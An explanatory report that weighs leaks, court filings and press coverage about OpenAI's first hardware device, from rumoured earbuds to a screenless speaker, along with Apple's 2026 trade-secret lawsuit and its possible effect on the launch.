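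Patent publications are a poor way to predict product launches, although Asianet Newsable argued that a reveal might be close because companies typically publish patents shortly before a launch. China's patent office normally publishes an application for an invention 18 months after filing, and publishes a design when it grants the patent. Applicants have some control over the timing, so a publication can coincide with a launch.

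### The simpler earbud

More importantly, Smart Pikachu wrote that there would be an "audio only version for 2026", followed by an "advanced SKU" (a higher-end model) once parts became cheaper. The advanced model was the one in the January leak, with a phone-class chip and parts that cost about as much as a phone's.

"Audio only" could mean that OpenAI had dropped the phone-class chip, the muscle and ultrasound sensors in the leaked drawing, or both. Any of these changes would have made the earbud easier to build, which made the second leak more believable than the first in that respect. A tiny battery can't run a phone-class chip for hours, but it can run a device that sends speech to a data center for that long.

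The second leak also made the sales forecast less reliable. Saleem repeated the forecast of 40 to 50 million units and the September launch in the article about Dime, but both dated from January, when the leaker was describing the more expensive device. The coverage of the second leak did not indicate that the forecast still applied. A cheaper earbud might have sold more units, or OpenAI might have cut its order because the product had become a stopgap.

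### Whether memory prices explain the change

Smart Pikachu blamed the delay on the cost of memory. According to Asianet Newsable, the leaker said the advanced earbud's 2-nanometer chip needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which was in short supply. That can't be quite right, because HBM is made for data centers.

Burch (2026) explains the difference between HBM and phone memory in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an article for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. Both are forms of DRAM, the working memory that holds whatever a processor is using. To make HBM, manufacturers stack several DRAM chips, connect them through tiny vertical channels in the silicon, and mount the stack beside the processor. This moves data extremely fast, which suits the large chips that train and run AI models. Phones use low-power DRAM, which is designed to save battery and soldered onto the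 circuit board. Samsung's Exynos phone chips work with low-power DRAM, and an earbud would have no reason to use HBM.

A shortage of HBM can still make phone memory more expensive, because manufacturers cut both from the same kind of silicon wafer, and a wafer Samsung uses for HBM can't be used for phones. Data centers also buy low-power memory directly. Burch estimates that one of Nvidia's GB200 boards, which combine two AI processors with a conventional one, uses about 30 percent of a wafer for HBM and another 20 percent for 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also found in phones. Each AI processor carries roughly 190 gigabytes of HBM, so by these estimates a gigabyte of HBM takes up almost twice as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of phone memory.

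The memory shortage was real. Burch reports that DRAM prices had risen more than 600 percent by February 2026, after AI companies began placing large orders the previous autumn. Stocks had fallen from nine and a half weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks by early December. Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

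Whether this was enough to change an earbud depends on how much memory the advanced version needed and what OpenAI would have paid. Suppose it needed 4 gigabytes and that phone memory had cost $3 a gigabyte before the shortage. The memory in each device would have cost

4 × $3 = $12

before the shortage, and after a 600 percent rise

$12 × 7 = $84.

The extra $72 is more than a third of the illustrative $200 used earlier for all the parts, and would be a good reason to postpone the product. But large buyers often have contracts whose prices rise more slowly than those for immediate delivery. If OpenAI's price had only doubled, the increase would have been $12, hardly enough to force a redesign. In either case, an audio-only earbud with a few megabytes of memory on its main chip would have avoided most of the increase.

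Saleem wrote that memory prices had made the 2-nanometer chip expensive. The processor and its memory are separate parts, although phone makers often stack them, so higher memory prices raise the cost of the pair without changing the price of the processor.

OpenAI helped cause the shortage, as Android Authority pointed out. In October 2025, OpenAI signed deals with Samsung and SK Hynix that could eventually give it 900,000 wafers a month, reportedly up to 40 percent of the world's DRAM. Burch notes that the two manufacturers together could make only about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026, and that OpenAI would probably not receive the full amount until about 2029. The deals therefore raised prices long before OpenAI could use most of the memory.

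The earbuds would have needed very little of it. On Burch's estimates a wafer yields about 2,400 gigabytes of phone memory, so 45 million earbuds with 4 gigabytes each would take

45 million × 4 ÷ 2,400 = 75,000 wafers,

or about a twelfth of what OpenAI hoped to receive in a single month. OpenAI could probably have found enough memory for the earbuds if it had badly wanted to build them. The difficulty would have been the price, since any memory it put in an earbud was memory it could have used in a data center.

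Burch also speculates that OpenAI was buying more memory than it needed in order to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to build an earbud around a phone-class chip.

The timing also suggests that memory prices don't fully explain the simpler design. They had already been rising for months when Smart Pikachu described the advanced earbud on 12 January. OpenAI may have changed its plans over the next few weeks, or the leaker's information may already have been out of date. Battery life and heat would have been good reasons to simplify the design even if memory had stayed cheap.

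### The fake Super Bowl advertisement

On Sunday 8 February, two days after Android Authority's article, people shared a video that appeared to show the device. It starred the actor Alexander Skarsgård, wearing silver earbuds that wrapped around the ear and tapping a shiny orb. A Reddit user posing as a frustrated advertising worker had supposedly leaked it by accident while complaining that OpenAI had pulled it from the Super Bowl. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian was among those who shared it. Business Insider's *A Reddit poster claimed to leak a shelved ad* reported that the post called the orb Dime.

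OpenAI denied any involvement within hours. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the story "fake news", and a spokesperson, Lindsay McCallum Rémy, wrote that it was "totally fake". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's actual advertisement during the game was for Codex, its coding tool.

Someone had put considerable effort into the hoax. Lawler (2026), in *OpenAI's supposedly 'leaked' Super Bowl ad*, found that the Reddit account's owner had been looking for bookkeeping clients in Santa Monica a year earlier. The technology commentator Max Weinbach posted an email, received a week before the game, that offered money to promote a teaser for OpenAI hardware featuring Skarsgård. The offer apparently came with a real payment of $1,146.12. The hoax also included a fake website and a fabricated headline under the name of a reporter at the trade publication Ad Age. Ad Age debunked the headline,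 according to Marketing Brew (2026).

The footage of Skarsgård was genuine. Far Out had asked in *OpenAI denounce hoax Alexander Skarsgård Super Bowl advert* how anyone had produced such a realistic likeness. Business Insider's *An OpenAI ad hoax mystery just got a new twist* then reported that the actor's representatives said he had starred in the video and sent the outlet a short clip from the shoot. Three people who post about technology online said that BrandWorks, a marketing agency, had promised them money to promote what it presented as a joint Super Bowl campaign with OpenAI. None of this coverage established who had paid for the film.

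OpenAI is unlikely to have staged the hoax itself, even though the hoax involved a real actor and paid promotion. The next day, OpenAI told a federal court that it had no marketing materials for its first device, which would have been false if it had secretly made the ad.

The video is worthless as evidence of a product, but it could easily have made the leaks seem better supported. The metal orb and the pieces around the ears resembled Smart Pikachu's January description, and the name matched the one from 6 February. Whoever made the video could have taken all of this from the press, but the offer to Weinbach shows that the campaign was under way before the coverage of the Dime leak. The hoaxers may have added the name at the last minute, or they may have been using it already, in which case the leaker could conceivably have picked it up from them. No public evidence shows whether the hoaxers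 or the leaker used the name first.

### The sworn shipping date

On 9 February OpenAI asked Judge Trina Thompson to postpone the next hearing in the iyO case from April 2026 to January 2027. It offered to leave the restraining order in place until then, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). In a sworn declaration supporting the request, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president and general manager, said that OpenAI would not use the name "io" for any AI hardware and had not yet created packaging or marketing materials for its first device. Complex quoted his statement that the device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027".

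OpenAI had a reason to give a late date. If nothing would reach customers for a year, iyO was in no immediate danger from a rival product, and the hearing could wait. But Welinder was also making a promise that OpenAI could keep just by waiting, whereas a late part or faulty software can make a company miss a launch date. If OpenAI had shipped earbuds in September, iyO would have taken the declaration back to the judge.

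Welinder's statement about OpenAI's first device covers the Sweetpea earbuds even if OpenAI had a different product in mind, because earbuds that shipped in September 2026 would have been its first device. The Codex Micro keypad, which OpenAI began taking orders for in July, might count as the first device instead. But Welinder was presumably referring to the AI devices that had begun at io, and an earbud from Jony Ive's team would clearly have been one of those.

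The declaration therefore rules out OpenAI delivering Sweetpea or Dime to customers in September 2026. OpenAI could still present the products or take advance orders that month, as long as they shipped later. It could also release an earbud as its second or third device.

T3's *Sir Jony Ive's OpenAI device gets a tentative release date*, citing Business Insider, explained that Chris Lehane's remark at Davos about the second half of 2026 concerned only the unveiling, so it did not conflict with Welinder's date. Complex wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026. That doubt was reasonable, because an early unveiling gives rivals more time to respond.

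Some outlets reported the earliest possible date as the planned one. Complex called February 2027 a "new shipping target", although a 2028 launch would also have fit Welinder's statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027* kept the phrase "at the earliest" in its text. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) called the date a delay, but it was late only relative to OpenAI's internal goal of shipping by the end of 2026, which the company had not publicly promised to meet.

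Judge Thompson refused the postponement on 10 March. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning 'Io' Name* (2026) reported that she thought OpenAI had not been diligent, because it had waited more than six months after completing its purchase of io to ask for the delay. On 23 April she granted the preliminary injunction and found that Welinder's declaration was not enough to show that OpenAI would never return to the name.

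This does not make the shipping date less credible. The judge was applying a rule that a company that stops a disputed practice after being sued must make it "absolutely clear" that the practice will not resume. A statement of current intentions seldom does that. She did not find that Welinder had been untruthful, and her decision on the name did not depend on when the device would ship.

In a March brief, filed after both of Smart Pikachu's leaks, OpenAI's lawyers repeated that the company's first product would not be an in-ear device. The timing suggests that OpenAI had not switched to an ordinary earbud since the lawyers first made the claim in June 2025.

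### The speaker report

On 20 February, Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu reported in The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Price Smart Speaker at $200 to $300* (2026) that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker with a camera. They attributed the price to two people with knowledge of the speaker, and the camera to one of them. They stated as fact, without citing a source, that the speaker would come first, though they presumably learned this from the same people.

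The sources were anonymous, but they seem to have been better placed than a factory contact to know the order in which OpenAI planned to release its products. The report was also consistent with the outlet's reporting from September 2025 and with the evidence from court, since a speaker is neither in-ear nor wearable.

Reuters relayed the report that the speaker would not ship until February 2027 at the earliest, the same month given in Welinder's declaration. The Information's sources may have confirmed the date separately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* attributed it to the court filing, so it is safer not to count the report as independent support for the date.

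The Decoder's summary also included Sweetpea and Gumdrop in the line-up and cited The Information, which could lead a reader to think The Information had confirmed the earbud. Reuters and MacRumors mentioned only the speaker, the glasses and the lamp in their summaries of the same report, so The Decoder probably added the two codenames from the January leaks.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Information cautioned that the company's device plans were at an early stage, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First ChatGPT Gadget Could Be a Smart Speaker With a Camera* (2026). Another product could therefore still have replaced the speaker as OpenAI's first device.

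### How the four compare

| Evidence | Who made the claim | On the date | On the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dime leak, about 6 February | One pseudonymous leaker, citing a filing nobody else has identified | Weak | Some support for an earbud project |
| Fake advertisement, 8 February | Unknown | None | None |
| Welinder's declaration, 9 February | A named executive, under penalty of perjury | Strong | None |
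| Speaker report, 20 February | Unnamed people with knowledge of the plans | Adds little to the declaration | Fairly strong for a speaker first |

The Dime leak contradicts the declaration if "for 2026" meant that customers would receive the earbuds that year. Welinder is far more likely to be right, because he was an executive who knew the schedule and faced penalties for lying. Smart Pikachu may have been passing on an old plan or a production date. A supplier could have heard that manufacturing would start in late 2026 and assumed that sales would follow immediately.

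The declaration and the speaker report cover different matters, but together they make it unlikely that Sweetpea would be OpenAI's first product. Neither is evidence that the earbud did not exist.

### The September date in later coverage

Headphonesty's *OpenAI Earbuds*, a buyer's guide with information up to May 2026, still described OpenAI's first device as a pair of earbuds with "a September 2026 launch target". It also repeated the figure of 40 to 50 million units. The guide did not mention Welinder's declaration, which had been public for about three months by then.

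Headphonesty did warn that OpenAI had not confirmed the month. It noted that no filing for an OpenAI audio device had appeared at the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees approval of wireless products for sale in the United States. The missing filing was only weak evidence, because such records often become public just before a launch. The sworn shipping date would have settled whether the month was right.

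The guide also gave the earbuds a price of $200 to $300, the range The Information had reported for the speaker. Its sales forecast was for an earlier version of the earbuds, but the name, month, forecast and price all seemed to describe one product.

Asianet Newsable had published incompatible dates even earlier. Its article on the Dime leak said the earbuds could launch in 2026 as OpenAI's first device, but also reported that OpenAI's device was due to ship to customers "next year".

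Coverage of the court case seldom mentioned Sweetpea, because Welinder had referred only to a "first hardware device". Someone updating an article about the earbuds could easily have searched for "Sweetpea" and found the January reports but missed the February correction. In July, Forlini and Herrera, writing about Apple's lawsuit rather than the earbud rumors, expected the device to ship "as early as next year".

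## July to December 2026: details of the speaker and Apple's lawsuit

In the second half of 2026, most news about OpenAI's first device concerned a speaker, not an earbud. Bloomberg described it on 14 July and again in early August. Apple had sued OpenAI on 10 July, accusing it of building its hardware business on stolen trade secrets. By early December, OpenAI had apparently neither unveiled the speaker nor released an earbud, and Apple was waiting for a court order that could affect the speaker's launch.

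### What Bloomberg reported about the speaker

The Information had reported in February that OpenAI's first device would be a speaker with a camera. In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would also have a battery and parts that move on their own, as Constantin relayed, and confirmed that it would have no screen. Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* that OpenAI wanted the device to feel like ChatGPT in physical form. Kanchwala wrote in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker* that it would answer questions, control smart appliances and go on sale in 2027.

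The August report said the speaker would look like a doughnut and gave a new price of $300 to $400, according to Pandey (2026) in *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) credited the same report. Bloomberg also reported that the speaker would use GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model, for conversations.

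These details came from unnamed sources. OpenAI's own people have said much less:

| Detail | Who it comes from |
|---|---|
| The first device is not an in-ear device | OpenAI's lawyers, in court |
| No delivery to customers before the end of February 2027 | Peter Welinder of OpenAI, under oath |
| Unveiling in the second half of 2026 | Chris Lehane of OpenAI, in January; Bloomberg, in July |
| A speaker with a camera | Unnamed sources of The Information and Bloomberg |
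| Battery and moving parts | Unnamed sources of Bloomberg |
| Doughnut shape, price of $300 to $400 | Unnamed sources of Bloomberg |

Bloomberg and The Information support each other better than Smart Pikachu and the Economic Daily did in January. Bloomberg described the speaker's shape, battery and movement, which summaries of The Information's report had not mentioned, so it probably had its own sources, though some people may have talked to both outlets.

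The Information had reported a lower price, though, of $200 to $300, so the middle of the reported range rose 40 percent, from $250 to $350, in about six months. Motors add to the cost, and memory was expensive that year. OpenAI may also not have settled the price, since it can change the price much later than the hardware.

The speaker only partly matches the "companion" that Sam Altman and Jony Ive described to staff in May 2025. They had said it could sit on a desk or fit in a pocket, but a doughnut-shaped speaker might not fit in a pocket. In *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, Wallace (2026) thought it sounded like a rival to Amazon's Alexa rather than to the iPhone. That is a more modest product than Altman's public remarks had suggested.

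### How it would learn about its owner

Bloomberg reported in July that the speaker would learn about its owner from conversations, its surroundings and the owner's email. In February, MacRumors had relayed a similar report from The Information, which said the speaker would learn about its users and their surroundings.

OpenAI has not explained how this would work, but chatbots that remember their users generally do it without retraining the model. Software picks out facts from a conversation and saves them as short notes. Before the model answers the next question, the software adds the relevant notes to the text the model reads. A speaker could do the same with its camera by saving a model's written description of a picture. It could also search an email account that the owner had connected.

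Suppose an email says that a plumber is coming at nine, and at ten to nine the camera shows the owner putting on a coat. A model would need both the email and the camera footage to detect the conflict and mention the appointment before the owner leaves.

Altman had said that the device should judge when to interrupt. It could hardly do that without watching or listening for much of the day. A small program on the speaker could look for movement and send a picture to a data center only when something had changed, which would save power and reduce the video leaving the house. The owner would still have to trust OpenAI about what the speaker sent.

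### Privacy and companionship

An ordinary smart speaker is designed to wait for a wake phrase before it sends sound to a data center. A speaker that starts conversations has to process what happens when nobody has spoken to it. Its owner can agree to this during setup, but children, guests and the people who wrote the owner's emails have not agreed. Because this speaker is portable, it could also end up in a bedroom. Notes on a household's habits would be useful to a burglar or to the other side in a divorce.

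Some of these problems have familiar solutions. A shutter can cover the camera and a switch can disconnect the microphone. OpenAI could let owners read and delete the notes, and could analyze pictures on the speaker without storing them, which a battery-powered speaker is better able to do than an earbud. But closing the shutter would remove much of what distinguishes the speaker from a cheaper one, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to make people comfortable leaving it open.

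The companionship objection is to the plan to make the speaker "humanlike". A device that moves, remembers its owner and speaks first may lead lonely people to treat it as a friend. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it could profit from that attachment even if it were bad for the owner. But someone who lives alone might simply enjoy the company, and a speaker that had learned its owner's routine could detect when something was wrong. Much depends on whether OpenAI trains the model to encourage the owner to call a friend or to prolong the conversation.

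OpenAI has mostly discussed these matters by describing how the product should feel, as when Altman compared it to a cabin by a lake. It has not said who can see the camera's pictures or how long it would keep them, and it may not do so until it unveils the product.

### September without an earbud

OpenAI does not appear to have released an earbud in September 2026, the month given in the January leak. The best evidence is a National Business Daily report of 19 November, in which sources said that OpenAI's first AI hardware would start shipping at the end of the year.

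The November report can be reconciled with Welinder's sworn statement that nothing would reach customers before the end of February 2027 if the newspaper's sources meant shipments from the factory. Moving finished speakers from Asia and filling warehouses takes weeks, so a company planning to start sales in March might want the first units to leave the factory in December. If so, the report is a sign that OpenAI was keeping to its schedule.

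### What Apple alleges

Apple sued in federal court in San Jose. Its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names as defendants Tang Tan, the io co-founder who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. It also names io Products and the two legal entities that make up OpenAI. Apple did not sue Ive or his design firm, LoveFrom.

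JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) lists six claims in the suit. Four are under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, and two allege that Tan and Liu broke their contracts with Apple. The suit doesn't involve the separate agreement that puts ChatGPT into Apple's Siri.

Under the act, a trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Apple has to show that it had such secrets and that the defendants obtained, disclosed or used them improperly. Hiring a competitor's engineers is legal, and engineers may use their general skills in a new job. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, so much of the case will depend on distinguishing their general skills from Apple's trade secrets.

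The most detailed allegations concern Liu. Apple says he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly wrote to a colleague who still worked at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." Apple says he then downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a presentation on making and testing the main circuit boards in Apple's products and a collection of technical files more than a thousand pages long.

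Apple accuses Tan of using its project codenames to question job candidates about unreleased products, and of asking them to bring "Actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". The parts allegedly included batteries, circuit boards and the shields that cover them. OpenAI also allegedly gave new hires an internal Apple document about how the company handles departures, so they would know what checks to expect before they resigned.

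The allegation about metal finishing involves physical products, not just files or conversations. Apple says it spent years developing a multi-step process that gives its products their look and feel. An outside company that helps Apple with industrial design carries out the process under an agreement not to do the same work for anyone else. According to Apple, OpenAI or io misled this company into thinking Apple had given permission, then had it use the process on items for OpenAI.

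If that is true, OpenAI received parts made with an Apple secret. The public complaint doesn't name the company, date the work or identify the OpenAI product. The product could be Sweetpea, which Smart Pikachu had described as a metal device. But a speaker or a phone could also have a metal case, and designers often try finishes on samples that never become products.

Apple's evidence came largely from its own laptops and servers, so it could see what its employees received from OpenAI but not what OpenAI's engineers did with the information. Apple inferred some of the rest, arguing, for example, that OpenAI had taken "unlawful shortcuts" because hardware had proved harder than expected. Apple also has an interest in slowing a future competitor, although that doesn't make the messages it quotes less real.

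### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied publicly on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). The company denied having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets, and said Tan had always told his team not to use confidential information from other companies. It published two sets of messages as evidence, and both support its account, though less strongly than it suggests.

The first set is texts between Liu and his former Apple colleagues, who kept asking him for help after he left. In late January one of them asked about the plan for an unreleased product, adding, "Even if you don't work here anymore". In March, Liu told colleagues which team folder to look in, and one recipient called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The texts show that some Apple employees were themselves careless about the boundary between the company and a former employee. They are also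 an innocent reason for Liu to know where certain files were, but not a reason why he would have downloaded dozens of them.

The second set is about whether Apple gave any warning. Apple said in its complaint that it raised concerns in February and that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI says that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. In the emails, Gross thanks OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a phone call that Chang had not made. Chang wrote to Apple's own lawyers the same evening to complain, so Apple was wrong to say that OpenAI never responded.

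But when Gross apologized the next day, he said only that his second email had gone to Chang by mistake. The first email's subject line was about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information, so OpenAI knew in February that Apple was worried about this. OpenAI also says Apple told it they were "resolving any issues", but in Gross's email those words describe one former Apple employee's offer to cooperate, not an assurance to OpenAI. The emails do support OpenAI's complaint that Apple did not follow up with it for almost five months.

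OpenAI might use that delay in its defense by arguing that Apple stood by while OpenAI spent heavily on its hardware program. IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Dyck, who called this argument "very weak" because continuing misuse restarts the clock and because OpenAI could rely on the argument only if it had behaved properly itself.

### From the injunction request to December

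On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, which would bar OpenAI, Tan and Liu from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information while the case continued, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win at trial and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The same day, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported.

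OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple argued in a 32-page brief that OpenAI was disputing facts, and that the court should settle them after both sides had exchanged evidence (MacRumors, 2026).

Apple's case against Liu became stronger on 31 August. *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) collected coverage of a filing in which Apple said that Liu had downloaded one of its circuit schematics in March, two months after leaving. He allegedly ran a simulation of the circuit and told people it was for work on power conversion. Apple said it knew this because his Mac mini had synced with the MacBook he had taken from Apple. The simulation would be evidence that he used a secret for OpenAI's benefit and didn't merely possess it.

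Apple also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence and said that others there knew about Liu's access, according to *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that Apple was using its own "sloppy procedures" to blame others. That reply might help OpenAI argue that Apple had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, but it isn't a denial that Liu used the schematic. Tsai said that there seemed to be a lot of evidence against Liu, but that Apple was suing OpenAI. An employer can be liable for what employees do as part of their work, so a simulation for an OpenAI project would matter far more than files Liu kept for himself.

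In September, OpenAI asked the court to throw out two expert declarations that Apple had attached to a 126-page reply brief. OpenAI argued that Apple should have disclosed this evidence earlier, according to The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026).

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records on a fast schedule and allowed Apple to question three people, as well as representatives of OpenAI and io, under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) notes that he granted only part of Apple's request and did not decide whether its allegations were true. He called some of Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

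Davila also said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued. OpenAI also agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). Even if all 14 employees had come from Apple, they would be under 4 percent of the former Apple employees at OpenAI.

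AppleInsider's headline went too far in calling the offer a seeming admission that OpenAI had the secrets, because a company that believes it has none loses nothing by promising not to use them. Still, OpenAI made the offer only after the judge had shown which way he was leaning. The offer also might not prevent a court order. In the iyO case, another judge in the same federal district granted an injunction even though OpenAI had sworn to stop using the name "io".

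That week OpenAI told the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that OpenAI wanted time to investigate and might file counterclaims. The summary of the filing does not identify the product, which could be a device or only software. If the accusation is true, it would not excuse anything OpenAI did, but it would give both companies a reason to settle.

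On 28 October AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported a further order for details of OpenAI's recruiting and how its employees used devices and tools. A month later Apple set out how and when it believed the thefts had happened, according to AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026). Dent's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (2026) reported Apple's count on 1 December. A company can list every drawing and test procedure as a separate secret, so the total is a poor measure of how much OpenAI gained. Judge Davila had apparently still not ruled on the injunction.

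### What the papers reveal about the first device

Apple's complaint contains almost nothing about what OpenAI is building. Apple mentions OpenAI's "first prototypes" but cites a November 2025 news article. Apple also says, again citing the press, that OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn for its own production and hired Luxshare and Goertek for components. However, Foxconn and OpenAI's November 2025 agreement was about data-center hardware. Although Apple knows these suppliers well, its complaint should not count as a new source on who would make the device.

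The parts that OpenAI allegedly wanted to see also do little to identify the device. Batteries, compact circuit boards and power conversion would interest anyone designing a portable speaker, an earbud or a phone. The candidates were bringing samples of their work for Apple, not parts for an OpenAI product, so an alleged request that mentioned back glass in different colors is weak evidence that OpenAI was planning a phone.

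If the court in Apple's lawsuit found that Tan had been dishonest about Apple's secrets, his June 2025 declaration about io's prototype would be less credible. But the allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI's lawyers made their own statement about the first product.

### How an injunction could affect the launch

In the week after Apple sued, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still planned to unveil its first product in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026). The report came three months before the judge's "highly likely" remark, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's plan in December.

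In its complaint, Apple asks the court to stop OpenAI from possessing, using or disclosing Apple's secrets and to make OpenAI return Apple's property. Apple does not ask for a ban on selling the speaker, so the effect on the launch depends on whether any of those secrets are in the finished design.

| What an order covers | What OpenAI would have to do | Probable effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
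| Files that employees took | Find them, lock them away and return them | Little or none |
| Work by particular engineers | Move them to other tasks | Some delay if they are hard to replace |
| A finish or circuit used in the speaker | Replace it and test the new version | Possibly months |

If a court order in mid-December covered the speaker's metal finish, and it took four months to choose a new finish, adapt the factory and test the result, the first acceptable parts would arrive in mid-April, after the earliest date in Welinder's statement. If the factory had already begun production, OpenAI might also have to rework or scrap finished speakers. An order that covered only Liu's files would probably cause no delay, provided that nobody had used them in the product.

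Earlier cases suggest that a complete halt is unlikely. JURIST compares the suit with Waymo's case against Uber over self-driving technology, which the companies settled in 2018. The judge in that case ordered Uber to return files and keep one engineer away from certain work, but did not shut down its program. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows a court, in exceptional circumstances, to let a company keep using a secret if it pays a royalty.

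The lawsuit could slow OpenAI even without an injunction. Its hardware staff have to answer questions and hand over their devices in the last months before a launch. Suppliers that depend on Apple may also hesitate to take on work that could draw them into the case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that, without strict controls, secrets could pass between customers that share suppliers. OpenAI could reduce that risk by choosing suppliers that don't work for Apple, but would give up much of the experience it wanted from its suppliers.

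An unveiling is easier to keep on schedule than a release, because it requires only a few working speakers and can happen before the court rules. But showing the speaker would let Apple's engineers examine its finish and construction for the first time. By 5 December, OpenAI had less than four weeks to meet Lehane's target of a 2026 unveiling.
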